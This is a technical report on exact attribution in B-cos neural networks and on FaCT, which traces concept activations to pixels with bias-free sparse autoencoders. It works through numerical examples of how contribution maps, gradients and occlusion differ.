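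Once the forward pass has produced the $a_j$, every factor is a fixed matrix, and the product of the factors is a single matrix. The school bus logit is the "school bus" row of that matrix times the photograph, and a pixel's contribution is the sum of the products for its colour values. One backward pass with the cosine factors held constant gives the row. The calculation can also start from any unit in an earlier layer, which is how FaCT connects its concept layers to pixels.

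Modern networks contain other parts that have to fit into this product. Böhle and colleagues showed in 2023 that attention fits, because it mixes its inputs with weights computed from those same inputs. Normalisation layers divide activations by their spread, which can count as another input-dependent factor, but the layers' learned biases and stored averages must be removed. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with attention, also add a learned vector to each patch to mark its position. That vector contributes to the logit but belongs to no pixel, so in these B-cos transformers the pixel contributions do not add up to the full logit.

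### Why training should align the weights

In their 2022 paper, Böhle and colleagues argue that because each unit's output is limited, a network of such units can reach its highest possible logit only if the units in every layer align with their inputs. They train with binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and keeps falling as the logit for the correct class rises. Training should therefore turn the weights towards patterns typical of the class, and a larger B should strengthen this effect, because it penalises poor alignment more.

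A single unit trained on two toy problems illustrates this. Both problems contained the same cluster of red points, but the other points lay in different places. With B = 1, the best weights differed between the problems, because a linear classifier only has to separate the red points from the others. With a large B, the best weights were the same in both and pointed at the red cluster. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, raising B made the maps highlight the right object more accurately. Classification accuracy fell from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5.

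The limit on the output can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 2023 networks brought back normalisation layers, which rescale each unit's output. Arya and colleagues point out in *B-cosification* that a batch normalisation layer directly after a B-cos layer cancels any change in the length of the weights. They dropped the unit-length rule and still obtained maps that localised about as well, so the exponent on the cosine probably matters more than the fixed length.

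### How the map gets its colours

B-cos networks use six numbers per pixel where most classifiers use three. The 2022 and 2023 papers both encode a pixel as

$$[\,r,\; g,\; b,\; 1-r,\; 1-g,\; 1-b\,],$$

with each value between 0 and 1. In the usual encoding a black pixel is (0, 0, 0), so it could never contribute to the sum. In the six-number encoding, black is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and can contribute as much as white. The six values always add up to 3, which Böhle and colleagues describe as giving dark and bright pixels the same amount of signal. Colours still differ in vector length, from about 1.22 for mid-grey to 1.73 for black or white.

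The encoding also makes it possible to read a colour from the direction of the weights alone, which is necessary because training aligns that direction with the image but does not fix the weights' length. An almost black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) points in the same direction as pure red (1, 0, 0) when each pixel is encoded with three numbers, but in a clearly different direction when it is encoded with six.

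A contribution map gives each pixel one signed number, and these numbers add up to the logit. The colourful images for which B-cos networks are known instead show the weights themselves. To draw one, Böhle and colleagues keep only the pixels with a positive total contribution. They rescale each pair of weights at a pixel, such as those for $r$ and $1-r$, to sum to 1, and use the first as the colour value. For example, weights of 0.03 for $r$ and 0.01 for $1-r$ give a red value of 0.75. The opacity is the length of the pixel's weight vector divided by the 99.9th percentile of all such lengths (the 99.5th in 2022), with a maximum of 1.

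The colours are computed from the network's weights, not copied from the photograph, so a recognisable yellow bus is evidence of alignment. But the picture omits every pixel that counted against the class, and its opacity reflects the size of the weights instead of the contribution, so adding up the picture's pixels would not recover the logit.

### One unit and several exact splits

The contribution map adds up to the network's output, but so do other maps of the same network. A single unit is enough to show this. The calculations in this subsection are this report's own, not from the B-cos papers.

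Take B = 2, $\hat w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (4, 3)$. The linear response is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, the input has length 5, and the cosine is 4.8/5 = 0.96. The output is

$$f(x) = 4.8 \times 0.96 = 4.608.$$

The B-cos weights are 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.576, 0.768). Multiplied by the inputs, they give contributions of 2.304 and 2.304.

This treats the cosine as a constant, although it changes with the input. The true gradient includes that change. For a positive response the output is $(\hat w \cdot x)^2 / \|x\|$, so

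$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = 2\cos(\hat w, x)\,\hat w_i - \cos^2(\hat w, x)\,\frac{x_i}{\|x\|}.$$

The gradients are about 0.415 and 0.983, and multiplying them by the inputs gives 1.659 and 2.949, which also add up to 4.608. Doubling both inputs doubles the output, and by Euler's theorem, gradient times input is complete for any differentiable function that scales in proportion to its input. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives the same two numbers because the gradient is constant along the path.

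A third split uses weights proportional to the input itself:

$$W(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\|x\|^2}\,x^{\top}.$$

Multiplying these weights by $x$ always returns $f(x)$. Any function that is 0 at the zero input fits this form, so being dynamic-linear is a very weak requirement.

| Split of 4.608 | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| B-cos map | 2.304 | 2.304 |
| True gradient times input | 1.659 | 2.949 |
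| Weights proportional to the input | 2.949 | 1.659 |

The splits differ on which input mattered more and on how the output changes when an input changes. If the first input rises from 4 to 4.1, the output rises by about 0.041, as the true gradient predicts. The B-cos weight predicts 0.058 because it doesn't account for $x$ turning away from $\hat w$ as the first input grows. The B-cos weight can also have the wrong sign. With $\hat w = (0.28, 0.96)$ and the same $x$, the first input has a B-cos contribution of +0.896, yet increasing it slightly lowers the output.

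In the original example, neither the B-cos map nor gradient times input shows the effect of a large change, such as setting an input to 0. Setting the first input to 0 lowers the output by 2.688, and setting the second to 0 lowers it by 3.168. These two drops add up to 5.856, which is more than the entire output, so no exact split of the output could match both.

In a bias-free ReLU network, the first two splits coincide, because the mask stays the same under small changes and the built-in matrix is the gradient. The third split is still possible, and the map can fail to predict the effect of a large change. In the ReLU example above, at (3, 1), the first input contributes 6 to the output of 5, yet setting it to 0 raises the output to 8.

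### The case for the B-cos split

Böhle and colleagues argued in 2022 that their matrix is the one "the model effectively applies to the input". This is a reasonable description within a single unit, because the cosine factor is the same for every input to the unit. The inputs therefore contribute to the output in the same proportions as they do to the linear response, here 2.4 to 2.4. The gradient mixes these contributions with the effect of changing the input vector's direction, which concerns how the network would respond to a different photograph.

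Splitting the calculation into an input-dependent matrix and the input it multiplies is a natural way to describe the forward pass, but the arithmetic does not require it. In the paper's pseudocode, a B-cos layer computes the linear response, divides it by the input's length to get the cosine, and then multiplies the response by the resulting factor, without needing to form the matrix. With B = 2, the 4.8 is used twice, once as the response and once to compute the cosine, but only the first use counts toward the pixels' contributions in the map.

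B-cos contributions have a practical advantage over true gradient times input in networks with layer normalisation. If a layer divides by the spread of its current inputs, doubling the whole input changes nothing after that layer. True gradient times input then adds up to 0 (apart from a tiny constant's effect, which prevents division by zero), while the B-cos contributions still add up to the logit.

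Groß and colleagues put more weight on alignment. They accept that ReLU networks allow a similar rewriting, but argue that the B-cos matrix is meaningful not only because it is exact but because it contains the directions the network has learned to respond to. This is a better argument because it depends on what training produces and experiments can test it. The most useful experiments compare the different splits on the same trained network, since all of them can be computed for it.

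For images, the main evidence comes from the grid pointing game. Böhle and colleagues joined nine photographs of different classes into a 3 × 3 grid and measured, for each class, how much of the positive attribution fell on the photograph of that class. Attribution spread evenly over the grid would score 11%. In the 2023 results for a B-cos DenseNet-121, the built-in map scored 92.1% and integrated gradients on the same network scored 50.9%. For a B-cos ResNet-50, the scores were 90.2% and 57.5%. The built-in map also scored higher than gradient times input on all four networks for which they plotted a full comparison.

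The grid makes this test better than an ordinary localisation test, because evidence for "school bus" is unlikely to lie in the photograph of an owl. The test assumes that the network processes each photograph in the grid much as it would process that photograph alone. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that the score penalises small contributions from the wrong photograph, even though these may be a faithful part of the map.

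Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *B-cos LM*, ran a similar comparison on text. They converted BERT, a language model often used to classify text, and scored several explanations of the converted network. The table compares two of them. They measured comprehensiveness by masking words and reported it in points of predicted probability. The pointing score is the percentage of positive attribution that falls on the correct segment when a text joins passages from different classes.

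| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, gradient times input | Comprehensiveness, B-cos map | Pointing, gradient times input | Pointing, B-cos map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 26.9 | 64.2 | 48.2 | 87.9 |
| Film reviews | 61.7 | 75.3 | 53.0 | 70.3 |
| Hate speech | 44.9 | 59.7 | 53.6 | 77.6 |

The B-cos map also did better on sufficiency for all three datasets. It had higher comprehensiveness than LIME, which estimates importance by repeatedly altering the text, so its lead is not only due to gradient maps performing poorly. This is good evidence that the B-cos split is more useful in trained networks. But these results do not isolate the effect of how the cosine is treated, because the map also holds attention weights and normalisation factors constant, which may account for some of the advantage.

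### Exact maps that are hard to read

An exact map can still look wrong. In 2023, Böhle and colleagues found that some of their networks gave every class large positive contributions from the edges of the image. The networks had no biases, so they learned to use the edges instead, which are present in every photograph and can raise all logits by a similar amount. They then used features of the object to lower the logits of the wrong classes. The map of the correct class therefore showed mostly the image border, which accurately reflected the sum.

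Subtracting the average map over all classes removed the border and made the object visible again. The corrected map shows what raised a class's logit above the average, rather than what produced the logit itself. This is often what a user wants to know. Böhle and colleagues preferred to change the training targets so that training put less pressure on the networks to collect evidence against the wrong classes. The new networks' maps concentrated on the objects without the subtraction.

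Many B-cos maps also show a fine grid. Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, traced the grid to layers that shrink the feature map by keeping only every second position in each direction. Detail too fine for the new spacing turns into a false regular pattern, an effect known as aliasing. The pattern is part of the network's computation, so an exact map has to include it, and blurring the heatmap afterwards would only hide it. Arya and colleagues instead made the network filter out the fine detail before dropping positions, and the grid disappeared from the maps.

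They tested this on chest X-rays in which radiologists had drawn boxes around signs of pneumonia. For a B-cos ResNet-50, the overlap between map and boxes rose from 4.7% to about 10% with either of two filters, but the share of positive evidence inside the boxes fell from 24.1% to between 20% and 21%. The maps are clearly cleaner, but the evidence that they locate the disease more accurately is mixed. Accuracy was 83.5% for the ordinary network, 80.5% for the B-cos network and between 79% and 80% with the filters. The B-cos networks detected about 75% to 79% of the pneumonia cases, compared with 51% for the ordinary network.

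### Accuracy, and converting existing networks

The first B-cos networks were nearly as accurate as ordinary classifiers on ImageNet. In 2022, a B-cos DenseNet-121 reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for the original, and longer training closed the gap. But this version replaced each ordinary unit with two B-cos units, and had about twice as many parameters. A version with one B-cos unit for each ordinary one was about the same size as the original and reached 72.6%. The extra calculations also made training and prediction up to 60% slower.

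By 2023 the best B-cos network, a ResNet-152, reached 80.2% accuracy, about 2 points below its conventional counterpart. The gap was 5 points for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, and 10 for the smallest vision transformer, but less than 1 for the largest transformers.

All of these networks had to be trained from scratch, but in *B-cosification*, Arya and colleagues start from a network that is already trained. They convert it to take six-number pixels without changing its output, by replacing each first-layer weight with half that weight on the colour value and minus half on its complement. They then set B to 2, delete all biases and continue training. They keep the ReLUs because a ReLU acts as a mask on its input, which is already dynamic-linear. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent for some of their networks.

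| Network | Original | B-cos from scratch | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 |
| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 |
| Smallest vision transformer | 70.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 |
| Largest vision transformer | 75.8 | 75.1 | 75.5 |

Five of the twelve converted networks did better than their originals, though they also had more training. The newer ResNet-50, the strongest of the originals, lost 3.6 points. On average, the converted networks took about a fifth as long to reach the accuracy of B-cos networks trained from scratch.

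In an experiment with a converted ResNet-18, the biases strongly affected the map but barely affected the network's accuracy. The network scored 47.2% in the grid pointing game with biases and 87.6% without them.

Conversion brings back the problem that pixels of one colour cannot contribute to the sum. The original networks take pixel values with the average colour subtracted, and the converted networks keep this step. The sum is still exact, but a pixel of exactly average colour is zero in all six channels and so cannot contribute, as was previously the case for black pixels.

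Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a piece of text, and kept much of its ability to recognise classes without training on them. For a prompt such as "A photo of a cow.", the map explaining the network's final output was diffuse. The map became much sharper when they instead explained a different average of the last layer's vectors, which gave more weight to positions that already matched the text. Both maps can be exact, but the sharper one explains a quantity other than the network's output.

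For language models, Wang and colleagues combined conversion with training on the new task, and used B = 1.5 because higher values worsened accuracy and comprehensiveness. The converted BERT was within about 1 point of ordinary BERT on news topics and hate speech, and 4.2 points behind on film reviews. Explaining 100 reviews took 0.08 seconds, compared with 0.76 seconds for the fastest post-hoc method they timed.

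A converted network can learn different patterns from its training data than the original did. In the hate speech dataset, annotators labelled 49% of the test examples containing the word "black" as positive. Ordinary BERT labelled 53% of them positive, the converted model with B = 1.5 labelled 57%, and the one with B = 2.5 labelled 74%. Wang and colleagues expect the clearer explanations to make such errors easier to find. But the explanations describe the converted model, so they can't show whether the original relied on the same words.

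## Tracing a concept's activation to the pixels that produce it

A B-cos network's contribution map divides the school bus logit among the pixels but doesn't identify the concepts the network used. FaCT places a layer of concepts partway through such a network and divides the logit among the concepts, and each concept's activation among the pixels.

### A dictionary between two halves of a network

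Parchami-Araghi and colleagues start with a B-cos network trained on ImageNet and keep its weights fixed. They cut the network at one layer, and the layers before the cut turn the photograph into a feature map. In two convolutional networks with four blocks each, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, they try cutting after the second, third and fourth blocks. In a small vision transformer with ten blocks, they try cutting after the fourth, eighth, ninth and tenth.

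The individual numbers in an activation vector tend to make poor concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models, repeats the usual explanation that a network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to undo this. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a much longer list with one number per concept, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has a dictionary with one vector per concept, and it rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the dictionary vectors of the few active concepts, each multiplied by its number in the list. Training adjusts both parts, without concept labels, until the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

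Let $F_p$ be the activation vector at position $p$, $E$ the encoder's matrix and $v_k$ the dictionary vector of concept $k$. FaCT computes

$$u_p = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(E F_p)\big), \qquad \breve F_p = \sum_k u_{pk}\, v_k.$$

Here $u_{pk}$ is the response of concept $k$ at position $p$, and $\breve F_p$ is the rebuilt vector. TopK keeps the largest responses at a position and sets the others to zero. The dictionaries hold 8,192 or 16,384 concepts. Most of the final models keep 16 or 32 per position, and the one for the transformer's fourth block keeps 64. TopK selects concepts separately at each position, so a 7 × 7 grid with 16 concepts per position could have up to 784 different concepts in one photograph. Far fewer cover 80% of the positive contributions to a logit.

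Parchami-Araghi and colleagues trained the autoencoder on activation vectors from ImageNet photographs. Storing all the vectors would have taken too much space, so they sampled some from each photograph, favouring the positions that contributed most to the predicted class. The dictionary therefore probably reconstructs objects better than background, except where the network uses the background as evidence.

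In FaCT, the layers after the cut receive only the feature map rebuilt from the concepts, so whatever the dictionary misses cannot affect the logit. In a post-hoc analysis with a sparse autoencoder, it could, because those layers would still receive the original map.

This adds little time to prediction. A B-cos DenseNet-121 took 104 seconds to process 50,000 ImageNet images, and the FaCT versions took 108 to 112 seconds, depending on the layer, which is less than 0.2 milliseconds extra per image. Explaining a prediction takes an additional backward pass from a logit to the concept layer, which gives the contributions of all the concepts at once. Each concept heatmap takes another pass from that concept to the pixels.

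### Why the dictionary has no biases

Sparse autoencoders normally do have biases. Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, give the usual formula for the TopK version:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $z$ the list of concept responses and $b$ a learned vector. The encoder subtracts $b$ from $x$ before computing $z$, and the decoder adds $b$ back, so the concepts only have to describe how $x$ differs from $b$.

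Both of FaCT's sums would fail with this formula. Let $e_k$ be the row of the encoder for concept $k$. Where the concept is active, its response would be $e_k \cdot F_p - e_k \cdot b$, and the second term doesn't come from any pixel. If $-e_k \cdot b$ were −0.5 and the concept were active at 20 positions, the pixel contributions would add up to 10 more than the concept's activation. The decoder also adds $b$ back, which affects the logit but isn't part of any concept, so the concept contributions would not add up to the logit. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore removed every bias from the autoencoder, along with the step that centres the data.

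The missing terms can be large. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) took an ordinary ResNet-50 that gave a photograph of a gazelle a logit of 18.3, then multiplied the activations at each layer by their gradients and summed the products. In a ReLU network without biases, this sum equals the logit at every layer. In the ResNet-50, the sums were far from 18.3 and were negative at many layers. Grabska-Barwińska then shrank the biases to zero and retrained the network to match its earlier outputs, which recovered more than 99% of its performance. The new logit was 20.2, and the sum at every layer was also 20.2.

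FaCT relies on the same property when it explains one logit with concepts from different depths. In a model with two concept layers, the contributions of the early concepts and those of the late concepts each add up to the same number. This property does not necessarily make the maps easier to understand. Grabska-Barwińska found that removing the biases hardly improved the best saliency maps from the ResNet-50, and concluded that completeness is not essential for interpretability.

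Without a bias, the dictionary also has to represent whatever all activation vectors have in common. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that some training runs produced "always-active" concepts, which responded to more than 60% of the activation vectors, and others produced many dead concepts, which never responded. Among similarly accurate dictionaries, they preferred those with fewer of either. In the early layers of the final models, a handful of concepts are still active in every image. They guess that these concepts supply the average activation vector, in which case they would act as a bias. B-cos networks without biases used the image border in a similar way. The sum stays exact in both cases, but an always-active concept's activation may be much the same for any photograph, and its heatmap still divides that amount among the pixels of the photograph being explained.

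### From the logit to the concepts, and from a concept to the pixels

For a given photograph, all the layers after the cut together act as one fixed matrix. The logit $L_c$ of class $c$ is therefore a weighted sum of the numbers in the rebuilt feature map. With $r^c_p$ for the weights at position $p$,

$$L_c = \sum_p r^c_p \cdot \breve F_p.$$

Replacing $\breve F_p$ with the dictionary vectors that make it up, and then reordering, gives the first sum:

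$$L_c = \sum_p r^c_p \cdot \Big(\sum_k u_{pk}\, v_k\Big) = \sum_k \Big[\sum_p (r^c_p \cdot v_k)\, u_{pk}\Big].$$

The bracket is the contribution of concept $k$ to class $c$. The factor $r^c_p \cdot v_k$ is the contribution per unit of the concept's response at position $p$. Since $r^c_p$ depends on the whole rebuilt map, a wheel response of the same strength can contribute more in one photograph than in another.

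The second sum starts from the concept's activation $A_k$, its total response over all positions. The ReLU and the TopK selection only decide which responses survive, so together they are a mask $m_{pk}$, equal to 1 for a response that survives and 0 for one that does not:

$$A_k = \sum_p u_{pk} = \sum_p m_{pk}\; e_k \cdot F_p.$$

The layers before the cut are also a fixed matrix for this photograph. Write $G_{pi}$ for the part of it that links pixel $i$ to position $p$, and $x_i$ for the six colour values of the pixel. Then $F_p = \sum_i G_{pi}\, x_i$, and

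$$A_k = \sum_i \Big[\sum_p m_{pk}\; e_k^{\top} G_{pi}\, x_i\Big].$$

The bracket is now the contribution of pixel $i$. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues spell out the mask argument only for the ReLU, but it works the same way for TopK. One line of their derivation has the symbol for the whole network instead of the symbol for the layers before the cut. The appendix has the right symbol.

In the vision transformer, the second sum has a remainder because the learned position vectors can also contribute to a concept's activation. The first sum remains exact because these vectors enter the network before the cut.

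The two sums use different weights of the same concept. The heatmap depends on the encoder row $e_k$, which determines what activates the concept. The contribution to a class also depends on the dictionary vector $v_k$, which determines what the concept passes on. Training makes the two vectors work together, but they need not be similar.

Because all classes share one set of concepts, the first sum can also help explain mistakes. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues show a photograph of a basketball game that a FaCT DenseNet-121 labelled as volleyball, with a logit of 3.7 for volleyball and 3.0 for basketball. They picked out one concept specific to each class and four that contributed to both logits, which they describe as a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt and limbs. They interpret the shared concepts as the reason the model confused the two sports.

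The shared concepts explain why both logits were high, but they explain less well why volleyball won. Both logits are sums over the same concepts, so subtracting one sum from the other, concept by concept, divides the gap of 0.7 exactly among them. A concept that adds the same amount to both logits drops out, and the concepts with the largest differences are the ones to examine. This subtraction requires the contributions themselves, not the percentages that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report for this photograph, because each percentage is a share of one logit's positive contributions.

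### Maps for one class, and concepts built from earlier concepts

A concept may respond in several places that do not matter equally for the class. If a bicycle is leaning against the school bus, a wheel concept might have a response of 3 at both the bus's front wheel and the bicycle's wheel. If the later layers multiply the first response by 0.5 and the second by −0.1, the contributions to the "school bus" score are 1.5 and −0.3. The heatmap of the concept's activation gives both wheels the same total, although the bicycle's wheel lowered the score.

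Combining the two sums produces a map that takes this into account. It multiplies each position by its weight for the class before going back to the pixels:

$$\text{contribution of } k \text{ to } c = \sum_i \Big[\sum_p (r^c_p \cdot v_k)\; m_{pk}\; e_k^{\top} G_{pi}\, x_i\Big].$$

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared these contribution maps with the simpler activation maps by eye and found no distinguishable difference, but they report no measurement. They show activation maps throughout their paper. The similarity is plausible for late layers. If the rest of the network treats all positions about equally, one map is roughly a multiple of the other, and scaling each heatmap to its own brightest pixels makes them look the same. After an earlier layer, more computation remains that could treat the bus wheel and the bicycle wheel differently. The contribution map is still the better choice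 for tracing the evidence for a particular class, because it shows where that evidence came from and takes about as much computation as the activation map.

The first sum doesn't have to start from a logit. With one dictionary at an early cut and another at a later one, the activation $A_j$ of a late concept is a weighted sum of the early rebuilt map, and the same reordering gives

$$A_j = \sum_k \Big[\sum_p (t^{\,j}_p \cdot v_k)\, u_{pk}\Big].$$

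The weights $t^{\,j}_p$ link the rebuilt vector at position $p$ to the late concept, and $u_{pk}$ and $v_k$ now belong to the early dictionary. In the school bus example, an early concept that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues call "curve" contributes 2.9% of the activation of the late "wheel" concept. A user can trace the curve concept to the pixels to see which curves it responded to.

Contributions like this connect concepts into a hierarchy, and at each step they add up to the concept's activation. But the curved-edge concept contributes only 2.9% of the wheel concept's activation, and other early concepts account for nearly all of it. The link is easy to mistake for an explanation of how the network recognises a wheel because wheels have curved edges.

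### What a pixel's contribution measures

The numerical examples in this subsection and the next are this report's own, not from the FaCT paper. They continue the earlier example with the input $x = (4, 3)$, now treated as a photograph of two pixels with one number each. A B-cos unit with B = 2 and weights (0.6, 0.8) turned this input into 4.608, and each pixel contributed 2.304.

A second unit has weights $\hat w = (0.8, -0.6)$. Its linear response is 3.2 − 1.8 = 1.4 and its cosine is 1.4/5 = 0.28, so its output is 1.4 × 0.28 = 0.392. The pixels contribute 0.896 and −0.504. The activation vector is then

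$$F = (4.608,\; 0.392).$$

Take a concept whose encoder row is (1, −1), which responds to the first unit and against the second. Its activation is 4.608 − 0.392 = 4.216. The pixel contributions follow from those of the two units:

$$\text{pixel 1: } 2.304 - 0.896 = 1.408, \qquad \text{pixel 2: } 2.304 + 0.504 = 2.808.$$

The pixel contributions add up to the activation, 4.216, as they should. The heatmap would show that pixel 2 supplied two-thirds of it, so a reader might expect the activation to fall by 2.808 without that pixel.

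Setting pixel 2 to zero gives the input (4, 0). The first unit falls to 1.44. The second unit rises to 2.56 because the input is now closer to the direction of that unit's weights. The encoder computes 1.44 − 2.56 = −1.12, which the ReLU sets to 0. Removing pixel 2 therefore lowers the activation from 4.216 to 0.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution in FaCT | 1.408 | 2.808 | 4.216 |
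| True gradient times input | 0.118 | 4.098 | 4.216 |
| Fall in activation when the pixel is set to zero | 1.216 | 4.216 | 5.432 |

The contribution of pixel 2 underestimates the fall because it includes only 0.504 for holding the second unit down, although that unit rises by 2.168 when the pixel is removed. It also leaves out the pixel's effect on the first unit's cosine, which drops from 0.96 to 0.6. The true gradient happens to come closer for pixel 2, but it is much too low for pixel 1. As in the single-unit example, no exact split could match both falls.

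A pixel's contribution is its share of the total under the weights produced by this photograph, and those weights change when the photograph changes. In a real B-cos network, comparing a pixel's contribution with the effect of removing it is even less direct, because no colour has the value zero in all six channels. Removing a pixel therefore means replacing it with another colour, and the result depends on which one.

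Concept contributions have the same limitation. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) compares three ways to score a concept's share of an output. Insertion adds the concept to an empty list of concepts and records the change in the output. Occlusion removes the concept from the full list and records the change. Gradient times input multiplies the concept's response by the gradient of the output with respect to that response. The paper proves that all three methods give the same scores, and that these scores plus a constant add up to the output, if the network computes the output as a weighted sum of the concept responses plus a constant.

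FaCT applies cosine factors after the concepts, so this condition fails. Suppose two concepts have responses of 4 and 3 and dictionary vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) computes the logit. The rebuilt vector is (4, 3), the logit is 4.608, and FaCT assigns 2.304 to each concept. Insertion gives 1.44 and 1.92, for a total of 3.36, while occlusion gives 2.688 and 3.168, for a total of 5.856. A user who plans to delete a concept needs its occlusion score, even though the occlusion scores do not sum to the logit.

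Kůr and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far the three scores can miss the total, based on how quickly the gradient of the later layers changes. In their experiment with a nonlinear decoder, the full limit was a hundred to a thousand times larger than the actual error, so a FaCT user could not use it to estimate how much the scores differ in practice.

### Concepts that stay off

For a concept whose encoder row is (−1, 2), the encoder computes −4.608 + 0.784 = −3.824 at $x = (4, 3)$. The ReLU sets the concept's activation to 0 and every pixel contributes 0, so the heatmap is blank.

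If pixel 2 is zero, the concept's response is −1.44 + 5.12 = 3.68. Pixel 2 was suppressing the response, but the heatmap doesn't show this. The blank map correctly divides a response of zero among the pixels, but a user could easily conclude from it that the photograph has nothing to do with the concept.

This could matter for the school bus. Suppose yellow paint activates a concept for taxis and a long row of windows switches it off. The windows then help to prevent the label "taxi", but the taxi concept contributes 0 to every logit, so the windows receive no attribution for switching it off. The same thing can happen in part of an image when a concept is on at some positions and off at others. Its heatmap leaves out the pixels that switched it off, even though they affected its total.

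The TopK selection hides competition between concepts in the same way. For example, a dictionary that keeps only one concept per position might also contain a concept with the encoder row (1, 0). At (4, 3), this concept's response is 4.608, which exceeds the 4.216 of the concept with the row (1, −1). The selection therefore sets the (1, −1) concept's response to 0, and its map becomes blank. If the first pixel drops from 4 to 2, the responses before the selection become 3.594 for (1, 0) and 3.606 for (1, −1), so the selection keeps the (1, −1) concept instead. Dimming the pixel has raised that concept's response from 0 to 3.606, although the pixel contributed a positive 1.408 to it before the selection.

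The selection keeps the 16 or 32 largest responses at each position, so a strong concept is unlikely to be removed. But a moderately strong concept that ranks just below the cutoff at every position gets an activation of 0, no matter how much its responses would have added up to over the whole photograph. Always-active concepts may make this more likely by taking up some of the places.

Part of the missing information is easy to recover. Before the ReLU, the value of −3.824 is the exact sum of −0.512 from pixel 1 and −3.312 from pixel 2, and a heatmap of these two numbers would show the suppression. Knowing which of the thousands of inactive concepts to trace is harder.

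Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem with language models, where their explanations, like FaCT's, include only active features (their word for concepts). They had found features for "can't answer" that stay off when the model recognises a name. Explaining an invented answer requires knowing why those features were off, but they don't appear in the explanation. The team found them by comparing pairs of prompts, one about Michael Jordan and the other about a made-up Michael Batkin, and examining the features active for at least one of the two. For images, a researcher could compare the school bus with a copy with the windows painted over, and look for concepts that switch on.

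The transformer version of FaCT has another limitation of this kind, because its sums treat the attention weights as fixed. Ameisen and colleagues also hold attention fixed. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, was given three options for the year the Second World War ended and correctly chose option B, 1945. The explanation traced the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)" but left out how the model determined that 1945 was right, because that step happened in the attention weights. Similarly, a FaCT transformer's sums can include what one part of the image passed to another, but not why the network connected those parts.

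### The rebuilt network and the original one

The concept contributions add up to the logit that FaCT computes. This logit usually differs slightly from that of the original B-cos network, because the later layers were trained on the original feature map and FaCT gives them an approximate reconstruction. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that ImageNet accuracy falls by less than 3%. However, two classifiers that each label 75% of photographs correctly could still disagree on as many as half of them.

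Kůr and colleagues make this distinction precise. They show that if the contributions add up perfectly to the rebuilt model's output, their total differs from the original model's output by exactly as much as the two models differ. Completeness therefore does nothing to close the gap. They also prove a limit on its size:

$$\text{difference in output} \;\le\; L_g \times \text{reconstruction error}.$$

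Both quantities are root-mean-square averages over many inputs, and $L_g$ is the largest factor by which the later layers can amplify a change in the activations. Better reconstruction therefore lowers the limit.

In Kůr and colleagues' tests on an ordinary ResNet-50, rebuilding the vector just before the final layer changed the output by about a quarter of the limit, and rebuilding the last feature map changed it by about a tenth. They say the changes were this small because the errors lay mostly in directions that have little effect on the logits, and because errors at different positions partly cancelled when the network averaged over them. Their dictionaries had between 5 and 50 concepts, so the figures do not apply to FaCT, but the reasons may well. A cut early in the network could be worse, because an error there passes through many more layers.

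The gap affects FaCT's two sums differently. With only one dictionary, the layers before the cut are unchanged from the original network and receive the same photograph, so the wheel concept's activation is a fixed calculation on the original feature map. Its heatmap therefore describes something in the original network's activations, and only the step from concepts to logits belongs to the rebuilt model. With two dictionaries, the later concepts are computed from activations that have already passed through the first reconstruction, so their heatmaps also describe the rebuilt model.

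An alternative is to keep the original network and treat whatever the dictionary misses as a term of its own. If $\varepsilon_p = F_p - \breve F_p$ is the error at position $p$, and $s^c_p$ are the later layers' weights when they receive the original feature map, then

$$L_c^{\text{original}} = \sum_k \Big[\sum_p (s^c_p \cdot v_k)\, u_{pk}\Big] + \sum_p s^c_p \cdot \varepsilon_p.$$

This sum is exact for the original B-cos network, but its last term has no interpretation. The concept contributions also differ from those in FaCT because the weights $s^c_p$ and $r^c_p$ come from different forward passes.

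Kim and colleagues' explanations of vision transformers and Ameisen and colleagues' explanations of language models include error terms, which can be large. Kim and colleagues accepted dictionaries that left up to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues describe a model that refused a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious code. Almost everything their method found on the scrambled text was error, so they could not trace the source of the refusal. FaCT has no error term because it discards whatever the dictionary can't represent, which may include something the original network needed for an unusual photograph.

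An exact match in output does not show that two models work the same way. Ameisen and colleagues replaced parts of a small language model with a dictionary that predicts what those parts would output. Without error terms, the replacement chose the same next word or word fragment as the original in about half of their test cases, which excluded the easiest predictions. Adding the error terms for a given prompt made its outputs match exactly. When they then changed some of the features in both models, the replacement predicted the effects in the original reasonably well a few layers later, but much less well many layers later.

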